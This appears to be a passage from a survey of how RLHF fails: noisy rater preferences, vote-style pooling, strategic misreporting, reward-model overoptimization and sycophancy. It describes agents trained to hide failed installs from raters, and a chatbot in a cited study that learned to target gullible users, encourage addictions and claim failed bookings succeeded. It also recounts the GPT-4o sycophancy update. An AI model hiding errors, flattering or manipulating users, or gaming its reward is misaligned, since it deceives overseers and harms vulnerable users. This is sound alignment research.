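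Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how consistently people scored similar items in two public datasets. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers used a language model's text representations to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

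The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 37% in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM. Across all PRISM pairs, the rate was only 20%. Both PRISM figures can be correct only if the less consistent annotators contributed few pairs, so the median reflects how many annotators are unreliable more than how much of the data is.

For a stricter test, the researchers took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where a person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in carrying out the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't apply to all ratings.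 It also depends on their judgment that nobody could have a real preference about a given item, and a careless click on the scale could look like a non-attitude.

PluriHarms made it possible to test whether rewording a request changes its harm score. Among 281 pairs of scores for requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two requests for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The less consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the inconsistency as a bias toward permissiveness and not just noise. Part of the 13-point gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. The researchers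 leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Both datasets contain scores, whereas the formal model assumes pairwise choices. Choosing between two replies may be easier than scoring one. The researchers expect preferences to be stable when one reply is clearly better.

When raters' preferences aren't stable, the formal model has a problem that more data can't fix. The model measures a rater's errors against the value they would place on what happened if they knew all of it. A rater with no preference between two greetings has no such value. If they choose at random, the algorithm learns that the greetings are equally good, which does little harm, but it makes no sense to ask whether the rater overestimated one of them.

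When a preference is constructed, a reply has several candidate values. One annotator scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Suppose a more opinionated reply would get 70 both times. The neutral reply is then better when the annotator is thinking about balance and worse when they are thinking about evasiveness. If they think about balance three times out of four, they pick the neutral reply 75% of the time, as would a Boltzmann rater who always values it 1.1/β more than the opinionated one. Someone who sees only the comparisons can't tell these two raters apart, and for the first it is unclear what it would mean for RLHF to favor the worse reply.

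The theorem's arithmetic still holds when a rater has no settled preference, but the true returns have to come from a source other than the rater. QuALITY's correct answers supply them, and a written standard could supply them for tact or harm. The installation example avoids this problem because a rater who misreads the log still cares whether CUDA works. The claim that training deceives raters is weaker where the rater's own reaction is the only standard.

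In another experiment, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited online to choose between two AI replies and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. This result has limited implications for RLHF, because participants had made their real choice before the swap and could no longer see the two replies together. They may have had a preference and forgotten it. Their agreement with the dataset's existing labels, only 56%, is more direct evidence of weak preferences. That rate is what one would expect if participants and the original labelers each independently picked the better reply about two times in three.

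Wu also trained reward models on data with a share of the labels reversed. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies for a small model, and reversing 33% did so for a larger one. A guess reverses the label only half the time, so raters would have to guess on about a third of pairs to do the same damage to the small model and about two thirds for the larger one. When half the labels were reversed, leaving no information in them, the scores correlated with reply length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean data. Random answers therefore don't guarantee a neutral reward model, and a policy trained on those scores could learn to write long replies even though no rater had asked for them.

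### Can timestamps reveal a careless label?

If people answer quickly when a choice is easy and slowly when it is close, the time they take could show how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such clues by ranking each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and training the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster ones. Comparing people only with themselves avoids mistaking a naturally fast worker for one with strong preferences.

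The method worked with simulated response times but performed poorly with real ones from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. On the same dataset, a version based on how many of four annotators agreed improved a benchmark score by 3 points over the standard method. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications. The result is indirect, since the researchers judged response time as a signal by the quality of the reward model and had no separate measure of preference strength.

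In the installation example, a rater who overlooks an error message may approve the log quickly. An algorithm that treats fast choices as strong preferences would then give extra weight to an approval that the rater would withdraw after reading the log.

Evidence on fatigue comes from a related task, sentiment labeling. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, and recorded the time of every label. Agreement among them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, with a clear trend for two of the students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling with little thought.

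The runs are weaker evidence than the fall in agreement. With the dataset's overall mix of labels, a random order would already give an average run of about 1.6. A student who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average runs of about 1.85 even if they considered each tweet carefully. With only three annotators, fatigue is also hard to separate from personal habits.

The students worked faster as the project went on, but here too they had spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on tweets they agreed about. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three had labeled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they labeled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a context and energy level. But the later batches were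 spread over many days and also overlapped with tests and deadlines, so the data can't isolate the effect of timing. If shared conditions influence the labels, high agreement may reflect those conditions as much as accuracy.

### A shared bias that averaging preserves

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who rate AI outputs under prolonged stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation, and that chatbots learn this preference. This is a hypothesis without data, supported mainly by reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers. There is little direct evidence about people who compare replies. It predicts that a rater's preference for validating replies should grow with their exposure to disturbing material, but testing this requires records that only AI companies and their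 contractors hold.

The paper's arithmetic is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose that unstressed raters would choose either of two replies half the time, that raters produce 20% of labels under stress, and that stress raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 0.15. The overall chance then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, to 0.53. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a difference in reward of

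ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't shrink this number, it only makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise. Averaging removes errors that are as likely to go one way as the other, but these all go the same way. The shift remains even if every label is independent.

If raters in the same workplace also tend to make the same choices, the bias becomes harder to detect but no larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, who provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of the choice rate is then about 0.07, more than twice the shift, whereas with 1,000 independent raters it would be 0.016.

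A difference of 0.12 matters mainly when the options are otherwise nearly equal. If the same shift favored silent logs in the CUDA example with β = 1, the suspicion needed for open logging would rise only from 0.83 to 0.85. But when two replies are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of the favored one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. A reply that the model gave half the time rises to 53% with λ = 1 and to 77% with λ = 0.1.

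Calling the shift a bias assumes that the unstressed judgment is the right one. That assumption is plausible when stress makes a rater overlook errors, but less so for emotional support, where a distressed rater may understand better than a calm one what a distressed user needs.

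## Many raters who differ from one another

Averaging across raters does not remove a bias they share, for example one that comes from their working conditions. Differences between raters often don't cancel out either, so a single rater with average views may not represent the whole group. The scores learned in training depend on how widely raters' views vary as well as on the average view, and this can reverse the behavior that the single-rater model predicts.

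If raters want different things, they have different returns, so there is no single list of true returns against which to measure anyone's error. If they want the same thing but hold different beliefs about the AI, the true returns are still well defined. Raters may also see different things, as when one opens the full log and another reads an excerpt. When their choices are pooled, this has the same effect as the random excerpts in the example of the deleted backups.

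More careful raters have a higher β, which gives them more influence. Suppose 70% of raters value A above B by 1, and the other 30% value B above A by 1. If the majority chooses at β = 0.1 and the minority at β = 3, B wins 62% of the comparisons.

Lang and colleagues have in mind cases where a written standard guides every rater's choices. When there is no such standard, the learning algorithm has to combine conflicting labels, usually with no record of who gave them.

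### Pooling by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell work out what the algorithm then learns. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. Their main theorem is that ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count:

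Borda count of A = average, over all options B, of P(A over B)

Here P is the probability that a rater drawn at random from the group chooses A. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its total recorded wins. Since predicted wins rise with the score, an option with more recorded wins gets a higher score.

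Borda count can disagree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose this information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of customers whose time it wastes and 20 for the rest. Its average utility is 3.2, but customers vote against it four to one, so training removes it.

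This can happen even when the majority is right. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. All of them value C at 2. A has the highest average value, 6, and beats both B and C 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for A. Training therefore favors B, whose average value is 2.8. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won.

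This happens because Borda count records how many options a rater ranks below a given one, but not how strongly the rater prefers it. A strong preference therefore counts for little more than a mild one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this may be an advantage, since an AI that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda count's tendency to favor consensus may also help explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", which people often attribute to safety training.

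Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda count and average utility usually give the same ranking if raters' values vary around each option's average in the same way for every option, and independently. Differences in beliefs about an AI are unlikely to meet this condition. Raters who all understand a visible error message agree about it, but their ratings of a silent log depend on how much they trust the agent. The disagreement is concentrated on ambiguous outputs, which are also the ones an AI can use to deceive.

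### A mixed group in the installation example

In the CUDA example with r = 5 and β = 1, the threshold for open logging is a suspicion of 0.5. If 70% of raters have a suspicion of 0.4 and 30% have a suspicion of 0.9, the average is 0.55, so a single rater with that average suspicion would train the agent to show its errors.

The trusting raters value a silent log at −3 and the suspicious ones value it at −8, while all of them value a visible error at −4. The trusting raters pick the hidden failure 73.1% of the time and the suspicious ones pick it 1.8% of the time. Together, the raters pick it in 51.7% of comparisons. The suspicious raters prefer the visible error four times as strongly as the trusting raters prefer the hidden failure, but their choices are only about twice as far from 50%, and there are fewer of them.

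The agent's episodes can produce five logs. Three follow a driver installation, one is empty, and one contains only an error from attempting CUDA without the drivers. Each Borda score in the table is a log's expected wins against the other four, assuming that developers compare all five equally often.

| Raters' suspicion | Average | Average rater trains | Hidden failure beats visible one | Borda score, hidden / visible | Pooled raters train |
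|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 0.4, 30% at 0.9 | 0.55 | Open logging | 51.7% | 1.88 / 1.86 | Hiding |
| 70% at 0.6, 30% at 0.1 | 0.45 | Hiding | 48.3% | 1.86 / 1.88 | Open logging |

In the second group, the average rater is trusting enough to train the agent to hide failures, but the pooled raters train it to show them. Differences among raters can therefore make deception more or less likely than the single-rater model predicts.

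The margins are small, and a different choice of comparisons can reverse them even if no rater's beliefs or values change. Three of the five logs can each arise in two ways, so there are eight possible episodes. If developers compare every pair of episodes equally often, as Lang and colleagues do in their simulation, the first group still trains hiding. But the second group now trains hiding too, with Borda scores of 3.09 for the hidden failure and 3.03 for the visible one.

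The main theorem can also fail for a mixed group. With p = 0.5, hiding has a true return of 1 and an average apparent return of 3.25 in the first group, while open logging has a true and average apparent return of 3.5. Training favors hiding even though its average apparent return is lower, so hiding doesn't count as deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification either, because the average rater underestimates neither policy. For the trusting raters alone, the apparent return is 4 for hiding and 3.5 for open logging, so by their judgment hiding is deceptive inflation.

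Numerical ratings would avoid this failure. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on ratings recovers the average utility. In the first group, the average is −4.5 for a silent log and −4 for a visible error, so training would favor open logging. But this works only if raters use the same numerical scale, and the inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms make that doubtful.

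### Why raters may gain by misreporting

Under Borda count, a voter can help a favorite by ranking its main rival lower than they honestly would. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a color. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red wins by 7 points to 6. If two of blue's supporters falsely rank red last, red's score falls to 5 and blue wins.

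In the first group of raters, the suspicious minority has a similar opportunity. They already reject hidden failures 98% of the time, so rejecting them more often would barely help. But they could claim more often to prefer an empty log to one showing that the drivers installed. Their true rate of choosing the log with the drivers is 73%, and lowering it to 67% is enough to push the silent log's score below that of a visible error. The agent then learns to show its failures. Misreporting improves the result here, but trusting raters, or people who want the AI to misbehave, could use the same tactic.

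This incentive differs from carelessness or bias because a strategic rater's labels depend on the labels they expect from others. To act on it, a rater needs some idea of how the labels are pooled and enough influence to affect the result. One annotator among thousands has little reason to try, but an organized group of users might.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a better policy by misreporting, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a small gain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies which rules are strategyproof when people report linear preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but in the first group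 it would still have a 70% chance of picking a rater who favors hiding.

### An early remedy and its results

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each output, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities for ten fixed values. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the output. Developers can examine such outputs or train the AI to avoid them.

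The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In the original data, a model could often guess from the prompt which standard applied, since the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behavior. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The method detected the conflict, as the text could explain only 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds of labels were combined, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

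They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply and measured how often each reward model scored such a reply above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
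| Ten fixed values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. The improvement came from using this score, since with their average scores the new models did worse than the standard one. The experiment's setup favored the method, because the relabeling created a sharp conflict between two standards. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on any of the scores.

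If the method recovered the spread correctly in the installation example, the cautious score would follow the most suspicious raters. A silent log would score −8 in the first group, which would train the AI to log openly. But when CUDA rarely installs, the cautious score would lead to the same overjustification as a very suspicious rater.

### What later work has added

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone aren't always enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. Their proof uses raters who always choose the option they value more. If half of them prefer A and half prefer B, the data don't show which half cares more.

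Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the problem remains even for Boltzmann raters, although their choices do reflect how much they care. They measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and every user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

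(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this expression is about 2.5. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one option at 1 and everyone else slightly prefers the others. With the right group sizes, every option wins half its comparisons, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one the minority cares about. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this expression, or about 6.4 for β = 5.

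A KL limit on the policy can make RLHF much worse. Suppose 97% of users value option C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value only B, at 1. With β = 5, B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A. This does no harm if the AI can choose C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, training favors B (average utility 0.03) over A (0.19). Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from this mechanism can grow exponentially with β.

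They show that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, always achieves the lower bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, so it doesn't have to compress everyone's choices into one score per option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy instead reweight the Bradley–Terry loss to make the result respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

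With the second group of raters, Nash learning would train the agent to log openly, whichever pairs the developers collected. With the first group, it would train the agent to hide its failures, because most comparisons favor the hidden failure, and combining the raters' judgments more fairly doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs. Distortion doesn't capture this problem well, since it measures utility as users judge it. By the raters' own estimates, the first group loses only 0.25 on average when the agent hides its failures, but the true loss is 2.5.

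Recording which labels come from the same rater can recover some of the lost information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that a learner can't recover the average reward from anonymous data, and proposes an approximate method for data in which each label is paired with another from the same user. In the first group of raters, for example, someone who picks a hidden failure over a visible one is 99% likely to be a trusting rater, so their next label probably reflects the trusting raters' view.

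Another response is to stop pooling feedback from different raters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average serves the second group badly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's rewards from a few of their comparisons. Personalization makes sense for matters of taste, but if some raters are easier for an AI to fool than others, a personalized agent would hide its failures from the easily fooled raters and report them to everyone else.

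### Users the AI can tell apart

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that produced this kind of behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

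In one of the four settings, users described a temptation such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics. When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to encourage addictions, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, push users toward harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views.

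The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they might approve of harmful replies. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

A model with a single rater of average tastes would predict that a chatbot avoids harmful replies that only a few users rate highly. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2% of users are gameable, the reply lowers the average rating by 3.84 points, so a chatbot that treats everyone alike will avoid it. Now suppose 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others mention how much they rely on the chatbot. About 65% of the users who mention this are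 gameable, and the harmful reply raises the average rating in this group by about 1.2 points. Reducing the share of gameable users therefore offers little protection if the remaining ones are easy to recognize.

The single-rater model can't represent this because it gives each log one apparent return, regardless of who reads it. Adding the user's profile to the log would let the rater's beliefs depend on it, but the belief matrix would then describe a whole population. The averages that define deceptive inflation would also obscure damage to a small group of users. If targeting makes 2% of users overrate a conversation by 10 points, the average overestimate rises by only 0.2.

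Williams and colleagues tested how much the profiles mattered, using a population in which half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first. When the users' opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to tell users apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

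After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Mixing safety data into the training improved benchmark scores without removing much of the harmful behavior. Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

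The simulation doesn't show how common gameable users are, because the researchers chose who would reward harmful replies. They also made sure that clues to these users' identity were available, and they acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic, including the tool that always fails and the risky actions that turn out well. Real users may give less consistent feedback, or reveal less about themselves before giving it. The way training examples were selected may also have amplified the minority's influence. If the algorithm ranks all users' conversations together, a 2% minority that gives the highest ratings could supply up to a third of the positive examples. Training on occasional thumbs-up clicks might have a similar effect, but its size would depend on who clicks.

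Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore expect it to learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal something about their views.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user feedback was involved in at least one widely noticed failure. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback, and that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

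According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

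OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering reply −1, user feedback gives it +2, and training adds the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The reply scores −0.4. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, it scores +0.2, and training starts to reward flattery even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

The account is good evidence that average results can look good even when a model has a serious problem. In a test before release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's own evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response.

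OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept everything else the same. The account also doesn't show that users had false beliefs about the replies they approved. Some may have recognized the flattery and enjoyed it, in which case the failure was that replies they liked in the moment didn't benefit them in the long term.

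The account also does not establish that the model targeted vulnerable people. Memory could in principle supply the kind of clue that Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Testing for targeting would require comparing how the model replied to different kinds of users, and OpenAI reported only aggregate results.

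## Reward models learned from limited data

The predictions so far assume that the algorithm learns raters' choices exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited sample of comparisons and must extrapolate to everything else. Training then pushes the AI toward whatever scores highest, including outputs unlike any that the raters judged. The AI can therefore get a high score for work that no rater would approve of.

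### Fooling the rater or exploiting the reward model

Suppose that CUDA has failed to install. The agent can hide the error, which fools the rater, or show the error and add an apology that the reward model happens to overvalue. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The table uses r = 1, a suspicion of 0.5, and a hypothetical score for the apology.

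| After a failure, the agent | Learned score | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Hides the error | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Shows the error and apologizes | 1 | −4 | −4 |

Both tricks score higher than plainly showing the error, but developers can tell them apart by showing the outputs to raters again. With β = 1, the reward model predicts that raters will pick the hidden failure over the plain error 88% of the time, and they do. It also predicts that they will pick the apology 99% of the time, but they pick it only half the time because they see the same failure in both logs. The agent is exploiting the reward model if raters reject what the model predicted they would like. If they confirm the prediction, the agent has either fooled them or done better work, and telling which requires seeing what really happened.

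The second round of rating has to take place under the same conditions as the first. If the new raters have more time or better tools, a rejection could mean that either the reward model or the original raters were wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends a similar check on any trained system, using human judgments held out from training. In Wen and colleagues' version of this check, evaluators approved of more answers after training, so those models had learned to do more than exploit a reward model.

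The two problems need different remedies. In iterated RLHF, developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest model's outputs. Fresh comparisons would correct the reward model's score for the apology, which raters don't value, but they would also confirm its high score for the hidden failure.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of exploitation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. When they optimized a language model against these smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

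One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. More data reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

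In these experiments the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, which is an automated version of showing the outputs to raters again. Because the gold model's scores were correct by definition, no output could mislead it, so the decline comes entirely from exploitation of the learned reward model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more recent case of reward exploitation, in a training run on legal reasoning. The reward used in training rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, until most of them reached the length limit.

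Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40%. The same square-root-of-logarithm pattern fitted very well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gold model again defined the truth, the ceiling limits how much raters' approval can rise. If raters are wrong, the true value may rise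 less or even fall.

### Accurate on average

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of such accuracy, concludes that high accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF but does not guarantee it. One reason is that average accuracy gives little weight to rare outputs, which training can make common.

Suppose 1,000 answers are all worth 0, and the reward model scores 999 of them correctly but overrates the other by 10. Its average error is 0.01. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so that answer makes up 96% of the trained model's output. With λ = 2, it makes up 13%.

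Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error, training can still produce a bad policy under some realistic data distributions. Similar problems persist with a KL penalty. The rarer the exploitable outputs are in the data, the lower the average error must be. Developers may therefore gain more by choosing which outputs to label than by lowering the average error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes this approach and studies how to use a limited number of correct labels to repair the reward model before optimization begins.

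Win rates can mislead in a similar way. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that when the reward model is the judge, the output of best-of-N sampling beats an output from the starting model N/(N + 1) of the time. With N = 99, the win rate is 99% even if the reward model's scores are worthless. The loss caused by errors in the reward model can also grow with the square root of N.

### What a KL penalty changes

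A KL penalty limits exploitation only if large errors are rare enough. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 100. Moving 5% of the output to such answers raises the average score by 5, at a KL divergence of 0.26. If it also overrates one answer in a million by 1,000, moving 0.5% of the output there gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.04. When the errors have a heavy tail like this, exploiting the largest errors takes the least divergence for a given gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that some policies then earn arbitrarily high penalized scores while their true value stays close to the starting model's. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, the best policy under the penalty improves on the starting model.

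The penalty also changes what happens when the reward model is perfect and the rater is fooled. The table shows the CUDA agent with p = 0.5, r = 1 and a suspicion of 0.5. The agent starts out equally likely to stop after installing the drivers, attempt CUDA silently or attempt it openly.

| Penalty weight λ | Silent attempts | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 2.0 | 2.50 |
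| 3 | 55% | 3.7 | 3.07 |
| 1.5 | 66% | 4.1 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4.4 | 3.06 |
| No penalty | 100% | 4.5 | 3.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the true return rises and then falls while the apparent return keeps rising. Gao and colleagues' curve has the same shape, but here the reward model reproduces the rater's judgments exactly. At first the agent increases its apparent return by stopping less often, which also increases the true return. Later it increases the apparent return only by replacing open attempts with silent ones. A fall in true performance during training is therefore not enough to tell whether the AI is exploiting the reward model or fooling the rater.

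An ideal designer would stop at a weight of about 1.5, but finding that point requires the true returns, which the rater doesn't know. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem does not carry over to training with a penalty, because its proof requires the trained policy to look at least as good as the best one, and a strong penalty can prevent that. With λ = 4, the agent makes silent attempts 51% of the time and has a true return of 3.0, compared with 3.5 for always logging openly. It still stops 10% of the time, which looks bad to this suspicious rater, so its apparent return is only 3.46, too low for deceptive inflation. Nor is this overjustification,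 since the rater underestimates this policy more than the open one. The agent does show deceptive inflation when compared with the starting model instead of the best policy, because its apparent return and the average overestimate have both risen.

The suspicion threshold of 5/(5 + r) still applies in a weaker form. Training makes silent attempts more common relative to open ones when suspicion is below the threshold, and less common when it is above.

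### When training makes a model more agreeable

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes the KL penalty from the start and defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under the penalty, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is now the learned reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

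Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a single prompt, the main result is

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / average of exp(r/λ)

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than correcting ones. Across many prompts, sycophancy rises if the average of these changes is positive.

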